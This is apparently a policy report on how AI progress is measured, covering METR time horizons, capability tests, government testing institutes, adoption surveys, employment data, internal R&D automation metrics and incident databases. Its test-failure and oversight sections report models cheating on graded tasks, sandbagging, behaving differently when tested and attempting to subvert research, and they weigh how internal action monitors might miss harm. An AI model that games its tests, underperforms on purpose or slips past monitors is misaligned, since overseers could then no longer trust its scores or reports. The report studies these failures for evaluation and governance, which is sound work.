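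Doublings of the time horizon also do not all represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This probably explains part of the increase from under four minutes for GPT-4 to about an hour for the models of early 2025.

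The general trend in time horizons holds despite these criticisms, and it is better evidence than any single model's horizon. A regulator would therefore be unwise to impose a legal duty as soon as one model's measured horizon passed a threshold such as eight hours.

### The ceiling at 16 hours

In May 2026, when METR added a result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. The strongest models succeed on most of the tasks, so the task length at which their estimated success rate falls to 50% either depends on very few failures or is longer than any task in the suite.

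In June 2026, METR reported time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. Counting cheating as failure gives a lower horizon than counting it as success. METR did not consider the figures robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to about a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months.

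In November, METR tried to raise the ceiling of its tests with an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added tasks that would take people much longer and tasks that were more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When they had to design new AI tests, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

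That weakness matters because developers can easily train models on problems whose answers a computer can check. These problems are also the easiest to put in a benchmark, so test scores may rise faster than usefulness. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked beyond software to areas such as self-driving and computer use, because AI abilities vary so much between types of task. It found similar exponential trends in other areas, but the time horizons differed greatly in length.

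Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the strongest case that the tests mislead. From the companies' own data, he puts the 80% horizon on real work at about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Estimates of METR's measure based on ECI scores are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure. These comparisons are rough, because Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure himself and the test figures are extrapolations. METR's hired testers may also take up to ten times as long as an expert who knows the work, which could account for much of the gap but would still leave a factor of three or four.

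### Four ways a test can go wrong

One problem with capability tests is contamination, where the test questions were in the model's training data. Evaluators guard against it by writing new questions and keeping them private. METR, for example, runs open models on its private tasks only through providers that keep no copy of the data. But keeping questions private also prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes.

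Mistakes are common even in carefully made tests such as FrontierMath, where 42% of problems had errors. When METR revised its suite, it removed 15 tasks and changed 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the marking program had errors or a model could easily cheat. A wrong answer key makes models look worse than they are, while a marking program that a model can fool makes them look better. Evaluators check for both by having people attempt the tasks and reading what the models did.

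More troublingly, a model might recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently. It might do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities (sandbagging), or behave better in a safety test than in ordinary use. Adding more questions of the same kind wouldn't help, because the model could recognise those too.

Evaluators compare a model's behaviour in different settings, read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers) and try to make their tests resemble real use. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning before release. METR concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, and it caught many cases of cheating. It also asked OpenAI to answer a checklist of questions to make sure the results weren't misleading, which means the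 evaluator partly has to trust the developer.

Reading a model's reasoning helps only if the model writes down what matters. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates how long a task, measured in human time, the model can complete without written reasoning. The time horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, but the estimate is imprecise because the model scored near the top of the test. The same researchers had earlier predicted that models might pass seven minutes by 2028. Written reasoning will reveal less about a model as the model becomes able to do more without it.

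The last problem is weak elicitation. An evaluator who chooses a poor harness, allows too little reasoning or gives up too early will underestimate the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a case from July in which GPT-5.6 Sol's scores were unexpectedly low, then tripled when staff let the model keep its earlier reasoning and compress its history. Evaluators now try several harnesses, tune them on practice tasks and check that the model didn't run out of tokens.

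Because of sandbagging and weak elicitation, a success in a test of dangerous abilities is much better evidence than a failure. A model that carries out an attack without cheating is capable of that attack, but when a model fails, the evaluator may not have found the right way to ask. This makes it hard for companies and governments to use test results to show that a model is safe to release.

### Government testers

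Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to test products that any customer could buy. Two government institutes now also test models before the public can use them.

The UK government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its test subjects include cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, and it also runs experiments on how well AI persuades people. AISI built Inspect, the open-source testing software that METR now uses. It has since released more of its tools and agreed to share research findings with its Australian counterpart.

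In May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements provide for testing before release and joint research, according to the announcement reprinted in OrangeSlices AI's *DOC NIST’s CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* reports that CAISI can also test models after release and had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

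The companies also give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards removed, according to HPCwire's *Commerce's CAISI Signs Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Testing Pacts* (2026). This is important for elicitation because a model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one, and anyone who stole the model or got around its safeguards could use that ability.

AISI's clearest published trend is in cyber security, where it estimates the length of task that models can complete on their own. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Task length would multiply by about 2.8 a year at the first rate and by almost six at the second. Two further models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend implied. In *How fast is autonomous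 AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI says it is unclear whether these results mark the start of a faster trend.

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", requires the model to carry out a 32-step attack on a company's network. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. With so few attempts, luck could explain the difference between the two models, but not how either of them finished at all. Two years earlier, the best models could barely do beginners' tasks, as AISI noted in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

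Mythos Preview also completed "Cooling Tower", an attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. According to Security Boulevard's *Beyond Moore's Law* (2026), this was a newer checkpoint of the model (a version saved later in training), and the earlier one had failed. A government that tests a model only once, before release, could therefore miss an ability that appears in an update under the same name.

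Both institutes depend on developers' cooperation for this early access, as do private evaluators. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that bank examiners must meet much stricter standards of independence. Companies can also limit what evaluators publish. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted the most important evidence from their report, saying it could help competitors.

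## Measuring use: business surveys, conversation data and employment records

Capability tests show what a model can do in an evaluation, but governments also need to know who uses AI, what they use it for and how it affects their work. Statistical offices survey businesses and workers, AI developers analyse users' conversations with their models, and economists study payroll records. These sources often seem to contradict each other, usually because they count different things.

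### How many businesses use AI?

The US Census Bureau has asked businesses about AI since September 2023. Its Business Trends and Outlook Survey goes to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, and each business answers once every twelve weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). At first, 3.7% said they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. By late 2025, the figure was about 10% (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*).

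The phrase about producing goods or services led to an undercount. Interviews found that some respondents who had answered "no" were using AI for hiring, accounting or project management, according to Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI in "any of its business functions". The Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, puts the national rate at 10% in September and 17.3% in November, under the new wording. It also notes that the old measure had taken since the start of 2024 to rise from 4.6% to 10%, so hardly any of the jump can have been new adoption.

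Multiplying the old figures by 1.73 to join the two series would probably distort the comparison between large and small firms. Among the largest businesses, those with at least 250 employees, reported AI use rose from about 12% on the old wording to about 30% on the new one by February 2026, a factor of 2.5. Five months of real growth explains some of that increase, but probably not all. The multiplier might also be wrong for 2023, when businesses used AI for different things. A statistical office can avoid most of these problems by testing both wordings on comparable groups of businesses for a few months before dropping the old one. A Census economist told Ramp that they had opposed the change because the Bureau would lose its record of growth since 2023.

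On the broader question, business use of AI stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By October, Willison's six-survey averages ranged from 21.1% for businesses with five to nine employees to 40.7% for the largest, so the national average must have been above 21%.

The wording changed again on 19 October 2026, when, following an executive order, the survey began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The Bureau also replaced technical examples, such as machine learning, with ones that include marketing, coding and customer service. The strange name might lead some businesses to answer "no", while the familiar examples might lead others to answer "yes". If the rate hardly changes, it could be because neither change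 mattered or because their effects cancelled out.

Businesses also report whether they expect to use AI in the next six months, which gives a government some warning. About 9% planned to at the beginning of 2025, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that the actual rate at the end of June was in line with that. The next winter, businesses' plans implied a rate of 22% within six months, which seems to have been right or only a few months early.

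Even with fixed wording, a survey's result depends on whom it counts. Most firms are small, but large firms use AI more, so *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, gets a much higher rate when it weights firms by number of employees. Another Census survey, reported in the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), asks workers directly, so it can also count people who use a chatbot without telling their employer. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

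| Who is counted | Share using AI | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US firms | 18% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| US firms, weighted by employment | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| US workers, on the job | 55% | U.S. Census Bureau |
| Firms in four countries, from executives' answers | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |

All four figures could be correct, but none measures how much people use AI. The executives who reported the 69% figure used it themselves for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

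### Analysing conversations without reading them

Developers hold far more detailed information about use, but most of it is private conversation. The Anthropic Economic Index is one attempt to publish statistics from such data without anyone reading individual chats. The latest edition, from Anthropic (2026), came out in June. The process goes roughly like this:

1. Anthropic samples conversations and anonymises the transcripts.
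2. Claude, the company's own model, answers set questions about each transcript, a method that Anthropic (2026) described in the January edition. It judges, for example, whether the conversation was for work, what it produced and how many of the decisions the user left to Claude.
3. Software groups similar requests into clusters, such as recipes or email drafting.
4. Anthropic removes clusters that are too small, so that a published figure can't describe one person or company. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a cluster needed a minimum number of both actions and customers.
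5. Analysts work with the totals and averages for the clusters that remain.

The privacy rule prevents analysts from inspecting the transcripts by hand, so they can't read a sample to find out how often Claude misclassified one. Anthropic checks the classifications against internal data where it can.

Earlier editions each used one week of data, while the June edition sampled conversations every day. Personal use rose from about 35% of conversations in Claude's chat products on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Data from that week alone could have led an analyst to overestimate how much people normally use Claude for tax.

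The index also matches each conversation to the occupation that usually does the task, which may not be the user's own. Managers made up 23% of the people in a linked survey, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Anthropic thinks managers probably use Claude for things other than management. Session counts also don't show which tasks matter most. In a November study of how scientists use Claude, data analysis was the most common activity, but the scientists rated generating ideas and gathering data as more important to their results, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026).

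A company that studies its own traffic leaves out people who use a competitor's model or none at all. Anthropic's June survey was even narrower. It linked answers from about 9,700 users to their sessions and excluded infrequent users. Only 12% of the linked respondents were women, and about 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers. The survey found that people who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job prospects. That may be true of Claude's regular users, but it is little evidence about workers who avoid AI or have lost a job because of it.

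Comparisons between countries have the same limitation. Anthropic divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a score of 1 means use in proportion to population. El Observador's *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude* reports scores of 6.40 for Australia, 0.96 for Brazil and 0.14 for Haiti, which means Australia uses Claude about 46 times as much per working-age person as Haiti. A country whose people prefer another company's model would score low however much AI they used. Because the index compares shares, every score would also stay the same if use doubled everywhere, so a government would need other figures to track growth.

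### How long agents work alone

An agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages. Anthropic measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of these turns lasted at least about 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, then became somewhat shorter.

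These figures aren't comparable with METR's time horizons, which are measured in human working time. They are also an imperfect measure of autonomy, because a faster model would finish the same task in a shorter turn. The number of Claude Code users also doubled between January and mid-February, so cautious newcomers could have kept the median steady even if every established user was delegating more.

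Experienced users supervise Claude Code differently from new users. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to intervening when something goes wrong. Another possibility is that people who trusted the agent from the start were more likely to reach 750 sessions.

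*No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Kharazian, 2026) uses Sunday activity to look for unsupervised agents. Kharazian, an economist at Ramp, a company that handles business spending, reasoned that agents working around the clock would be as active on weekends as on weekdays. If businesses used AI evenly through the week, Sunday would account for 14.3% of tokens. It accounted for 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 and 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card transactions. Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use.

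A reader of the article objected that customers' questions and other work mostly arrive on weekdays, so even a fully autonomous agent would do little on Sundays. That seems right for customer service, but less so for an agent with a long list of software to write. Autonomous use could also have grown while the weekend share fell, if ordinary office use grew faster. The weekend figures are fairly good evidence against a large number of agents running nonstop, but they don't show how closely people supervise agents during the week. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that even at Anthropic, agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input.

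### Jobs and output

Most businesses report that AI has not changed how many people they employ. When the Census Bureau asked in the winter of 2025–26 about effects on total employment over six months, 95.7% of answers were "no change", 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease, according to Tabarrok. Nine in ten of the executives in the four-country survey saw no effect on employment or productivity over three years. But a question about total employment would not show whether a firm is hiring fewer young people while keeping the same headcount.

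In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP payroll records covering millions of US workers up to June 2026. They found no widespread job losses, but employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

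The 19% is easy to misread as a fall in employment. Their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), gives the underlying figures. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of young workers fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. The gap is therefore:

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 19%

Even if employment in the exposed occupations had stayed level, growth elsewhere would have produced a gap of 9%, nearly half of the headline number.

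It is harder to tell whether AI caused the gap. Remote work could explain it, since people can do many of the exposed jobs from home, and employers may be reluctant to hire beginners they can't train in person. So could higher interest rates, which discourage hiring. But the gap remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for both, and when they excluded technology firms. The gap was 15% in July 2025 and has kept widening since, long after interest rates peaked. Employment has fallen mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and is flat or rising where AI mostly complements the worker.

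The researchers also acknowledge reasons for doubt. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of it appeared before generative AI was in wide use. The gap is also larger in their ADP sample than in national surveys. After improvements to the data, estimates that allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring became more sensitive to the choice of method. A brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, cites other US and British research with similar findings about the hiring of young workers, so the result is less likely to be a quirk of one payroll company's data. The evidence that these young workers have fallen behind is considerably stronger than the evidence that AI is responsible.

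Survey evidence on output is also hard to interpret. Among US workers who had used AI in the previous week, 31% said it had saved them one to two hours, yet most executives saw no gain in productivity. That saving is 2.5% to 5% of a 40-hour week, which is small enough for an executive to miss when averaged over a workforce in which many people don't use AI. Workers may also overestimate the time they save, or spend it on tasks that add nothing to sales. Survey answers alone can't separate these explanations, so a government would need to compare firms' output before and after they adopt AI.

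### Dependence and rare harm

For long-term governance, dependence on AI matters more than the number of users because, in Collingridge's account, dependence is what makes a technology so difficult to control later. The Census question about how many extra hours people would have needed without AI comes closest to measuring dependence. The answers suggest that most workers could manage without AI for now. Programmers may find this harder, since Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic's data up to April 2026. Surveys could also ask businesses which functions would stop if their AI provider failed and how long a replacement would take. The answers would give governments earlier warning of entrenchment than adoption rates do.

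Usage statistics are much less helpful for measuring rare, severe harm. In its study of agents, Anthropic examined 998,481 actions by customers' agents and judged only 0.8% of them, about 8,000, irreversible. If one action in ten million did serious damage, a random sample of a million would have only about a 10% chance of including one. Even if analysts found none in such a sample, the true rate could be as high as three in a million (at 95% confidence), or 3,000 harmful actions per billion.

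Even if the sample included an unusual action, the results probably wouldn't show it. The action would likely fall into a small cluster, which the privacy rule removes, or into a large harmless one, where it would barely change the average. Anthropic also often can't tell whether an action was real, and it suspects that many of the apparent data thefts in its sample were tests.

Anthropic reports severe misuse separately, based on individual investigations. The company's September 2026 report covers cases it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyber attacks, surveillance and weapons development, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Misuse Dossier And 2030 Economic Model* (2026). These cases show what kinds of harm have occurred, but they exclude undetected misuse, and calculating a rate from them also requires usage totals.

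## What developers see inside their own companies

Surveys and usage data describe AI that customers already have. Developers also use newer, unreleased models to write code, run experiments and help build the next ones. Whittlestone and Clark's scheme would not have covered this internal use.

For long-term governance, the most useful internal evidence concerns AI R&D automation, the extent to which AI systems do the work of developing further AI systems. Automation could shorten the time governments have to prepare. If a legislature expects some capability in four years and developers start working twice as fast, it has two years to prepare. Public benchmarks measure how good a finished model is, so, as Anthropic has pointed out, they can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development. Outsiders have therefore relied on proxies such as computing power and energy, which Epoch AI describes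 as easy to measure but not what people want to know.

### What the companies report

Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors in early 2026 that AI generates 50% of Google's new code, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's shared code base in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's engineers were also merging about eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, but the real gain in productivity is unclear.

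In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company examined internal work records, including Slack messages, and rated the work on a scale devised by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic says Claude "leads" work at AL4. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI R&D in February and 26% in August, and did none at AL5.

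That rise may exaggerate how much Claude changed. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above in August, so roughly two thirds was at AL3, just below the "leads" level. If many tasks were already close to the boundary in February, a modest improvement could have pushed many over it.

The same month, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had still needed a person to step in.

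| Company | Claim | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 50% | New code across the company | Whether the code is for AI research |
| Anthropic | Over 80% | Merged code | Who decided what to build |
| Anthropic | 26% | AI R&D work that Claude leads | How much each task contributes to progress |
| OpenAI | "Research intern" | Ability to do certain research tasks | How much of OpenAI's research the system does |

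Nobody can rank the three companies from these figures. Google employs many engineers who don't work on AI models, and OpenAI's claim isn't a share. Anthropic's two percentages are consistent with each other, since Claude can write most of the code for a project that a person planned and directed closely. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic thinks other developers could reproduce its index and that third parties could validate the results. That would make the companies easier to compare if they also agreed on what counts as a task.

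None of the figures measures the speed of research either. Suppose coding takes 40% of a project's time. If AI made the coding instantaneous, the other 60% would still take as long as before, and the project would go only 1.67 times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a task that isn't sped up limits the overall speedup. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic has run into this problem, and human code review is now the constraint.

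Choosing what to investigate could be another bottleneck, but AI seems to be improving at that too. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of the next step in a research project with the human researcher's. The Next Web reports that Claude's success rate in these comparisons rose from 51% to 64%.

### Is AI research speeding up?

Anthropic had earlier reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. But in November 2026, after an 11-week study of the company's data, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, the journalists Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. Anthropic's models had gained as much on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years to October 2025.

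METR's researchers disagreed about some of this. The faster pace might apply only to tasks that a computer can grade, or Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, which would make the latest year look better. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause, but that doesn't prove AI was the cause. Its best guess was that AI was responsible for much of the acceleration, though better training data could also have contributed.

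Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold at compressing two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. METR reported a similar finding but compared the past year with 2023–2025, so its finding doesn't establish whether Anthropic has crossed that threshold.

In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), Naam, who had criticised METR's time horizons, takes the opposite view to METR and reads OpenAI's data as showing flat performance on the company's real research tasks. Both could be right, since they studied different companies and a model can improve quickly on well-specified tasks while its performance on real research, which has vague goals, hardly changes.

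A doubled pace would also be much less dramatic than an acceleration that feeds itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and training compute. In their basic model, this happens when:

return to research × research response × capability response > 1

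The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple each year, so the return is 1. The capability response is the number of ECI points a model gains when efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7), which they estimate at 6.5. The research response is how much one more ECI point adds to research effort. For the product of these three numbers to exceed 1, the research response has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

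To estimate the research response, they use a survey in which Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 ECI points since Claude Code came out in February 2025. This gives:

ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.087

That is about 9% per point, well below 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, so the true value may be even lower.

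The conclusion that the loop is "not yet" self-sustaining is fragile. The 9% is an average, and they expect the response to be rising. If the last eight of the sixteen points had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent response would be about 17%, above the threshold. The return to research is just as uncertain. One estimate they cite has algorithmic efficiency improving tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7%. But OpenAI has sharply increased the computing power it gives to internal coding agents. If research effort is growing faster than they assumed, the return is lower and the threshold higher.

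Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate alone, so a government that watched only productivity or employment might miss an acceleration inside the laboratories, at least until it spread to other kinds of work.

### What better measures would detect

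Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics that developers could track. The table gives six of them, with the authors' ratings of how commercially sensitive each would be.

| Metric | What a rise could mean | What else could cause it | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time spent directing and checking AI | AI is taking over hands-on research | New company priorities | Low to moderate |
| Share of compute used to run AI internally | Agents are doing more research | Less demand from customers | High |
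| Compute as a share of R&D spending | Machines are replacing labour | Bigger training runs or dearer chips | Moderate |
| Defects in AI-made work, by level of human review | Oversight is falling behind | A looser definition of "defect" | Moderate to high |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | The work needs closer oversight | Misunderstood instructions | Moderate to high |
| Yearly gain in compute efficiency | Progress is faster | Better data, with no automation | Low to moderate |

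Any one metric could change for harmless reasons, so Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. For example, if staff spent more time checking AI and defects still rose, it would be hard to attribute the rise to a change in priorities. They define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could widen this gap, because agents produce more work than people can review, or narrow it, because agents leave detailed logs and can help with the checking.

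Companies have published some of this data, but often in a form that is hard to use. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, but it could now be 5% or 50%. Cunningham and colleagues' calculation depends on how much developers spend on running AI for research, but they found no public data on this.

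Anthropic has released more about oversight. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time, according to Mint. A monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. That month it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. A second system reviews transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review. People see about 50 of those.

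These numbers don't show how many harmful actions the monitor missed. For readers to estimate that, Anthropic would also have to publish the monitor's detection rate. Chan and colleagues suggest measuring this rate by instructing an AI to sabotage research in a controlled test. If half of the 21,000 blocks were justified and the monitor caught 90% of harmful actions, about 1,200 would have got through. If it caught only half, over 10,000 would have got through, but the published block rate would be the same.

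Anthropic also reported that safety work received about 6% of its AI R&D compute and 12% of the compute for AI-driven research. These figures cover a single week in July, so they can't show a trend, but repeating the measurement would show whether safety research was keeping up with the rest of AI R&D.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that none of the two companies' figures measures whether staff still understand the research. People can approve every change without understanding it. The paper also notes that neither company has proposed a level at which its metrics would trigger limits.

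Most of the 14 metrics are lagging indicators and could be falsely reassuring. If AI did nearly all of a laboratory's work but people still had to set the research direction, progress might speed up only a little. Automating that last task could speed up progress enormously while barely changing the measured level of automation. A regulator should therefore ask which tasks still depend on people, as well as what percentage AI has taken over.

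### Checking the companies' claims

Developers have reasons to overstate or understate these figures. High automation impresses investors, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public when METR's November report came out. High automation may also alarm governments, and Chan and colleagues warn that companies could understate it for fear of intervention.

Outsiders can check a company's conclusions by inspecting the evidence behind them. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated R&D and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had also shown that people are poor at judging how much AI helps them. Anthropic's report had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed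 up research substantially before fully automating it. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate also rests on a survey of Anthropic's staff, so it has some of the same weaknesses.

METR had far better evidence for its November report, including interviews with researchers and benchmark scores for unreleased models. But readers could see much less of it because of Anthropic's redactions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that publishing the details could show others how to go faster.

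This is a good reason to withhold a training method, but a weaker one to withhold an estimate of the rate of progress, because a competitor would learn little from the estimate about how to match that rate. Chan and Huamani report that the redactions limited what METR could say about the rate of progress. As a compromise, developers could give sensitive figures to a government in confidence, or the government could publish only industry-wide totals, as Chan and colleagues recommend. An evaluator could also state publicly whether the redactions would change a reader's conclusions, without revealing any secrets.

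METR is more independent than a paid consultant because it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. But it accepts free model access and computing credits from developers, and it saw Anthropic's records by invitation. A company that disliked a report could choose not to invite the evaluator back.

Embedded evaluators would have more lasting access. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give independent evaluators the same access that employees have. They would be able to assess whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and examine a model's alignment during training, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic repeated the pledge a few days later and said the evaluators would come from several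 organisations.

Such evaluators could notice what a one-off inspection would miss, such as managers routinely waiving a written rule. After months inside a company, they might also become too sympathetic to it, which is an argument for rotating them and having someone other than the company choose them. The pledge seems to have produced little public evidence so far. METR's review comes closest, but McCandlish said it began well before the pledge and was separate from it. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 also provides for outside auditors.

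Employees are another source of evidence, and they may know about problems that an evaluator wouldn't think to ask about. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a public post. The post is evidence that someone with inside knowledge was alarmed, but outsiders can't verify a general accusation. An employee with a protected channel could give a regulator the relevant test results or messages, and the regulator could check them without publishing trade secrets. Some whistleblower laws now offer this protection.

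An employee may see only one team's work, misjudge it or have a grievance, so a disclosure is best used as a reason to inspect records. If automation means a laboratory needs far fewer researchers, fewer people will be able to notice and report problems.

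## What incident records show: public databases and the investigated cases of 2026

Outsiders learn about a developer's internal work only when the company or an employee releases something. Harm is often easier to track because the people it affects can report it. Several public databases collect these reports, mostly from the press, and hold thousands of events, many of them known only from one or two news stories. In 2026, developers also disclosed cases in which their own AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers or sent them false information. These cases are few, but the timing of some is known almost to the hour.

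### Four public databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) accepts reports from anyone. Its editors decide which events to include, under rules they extend as new kinds of case come in, and give each incident a number. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) explains that the AIID covers alleged harm and near harm in which an AI system played a part. An entry records what somebody has reported, and most titles contain "reportedly", "allegedly" or "purportedly".

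Incident numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted the 148 incidents added from May to July into ten groups. The largest were scams and impersonation (27), political influence operations (25), errors in court filings, journalism and other formal records (19), and cases involving robotaxis, robots and other physical machines (18). AI agents and cyber attacks accounted for 11. Deepfakes made up 179 of the 346 cases logged in 2025, according to a Cybernews analysis reported by TechRound (2026).

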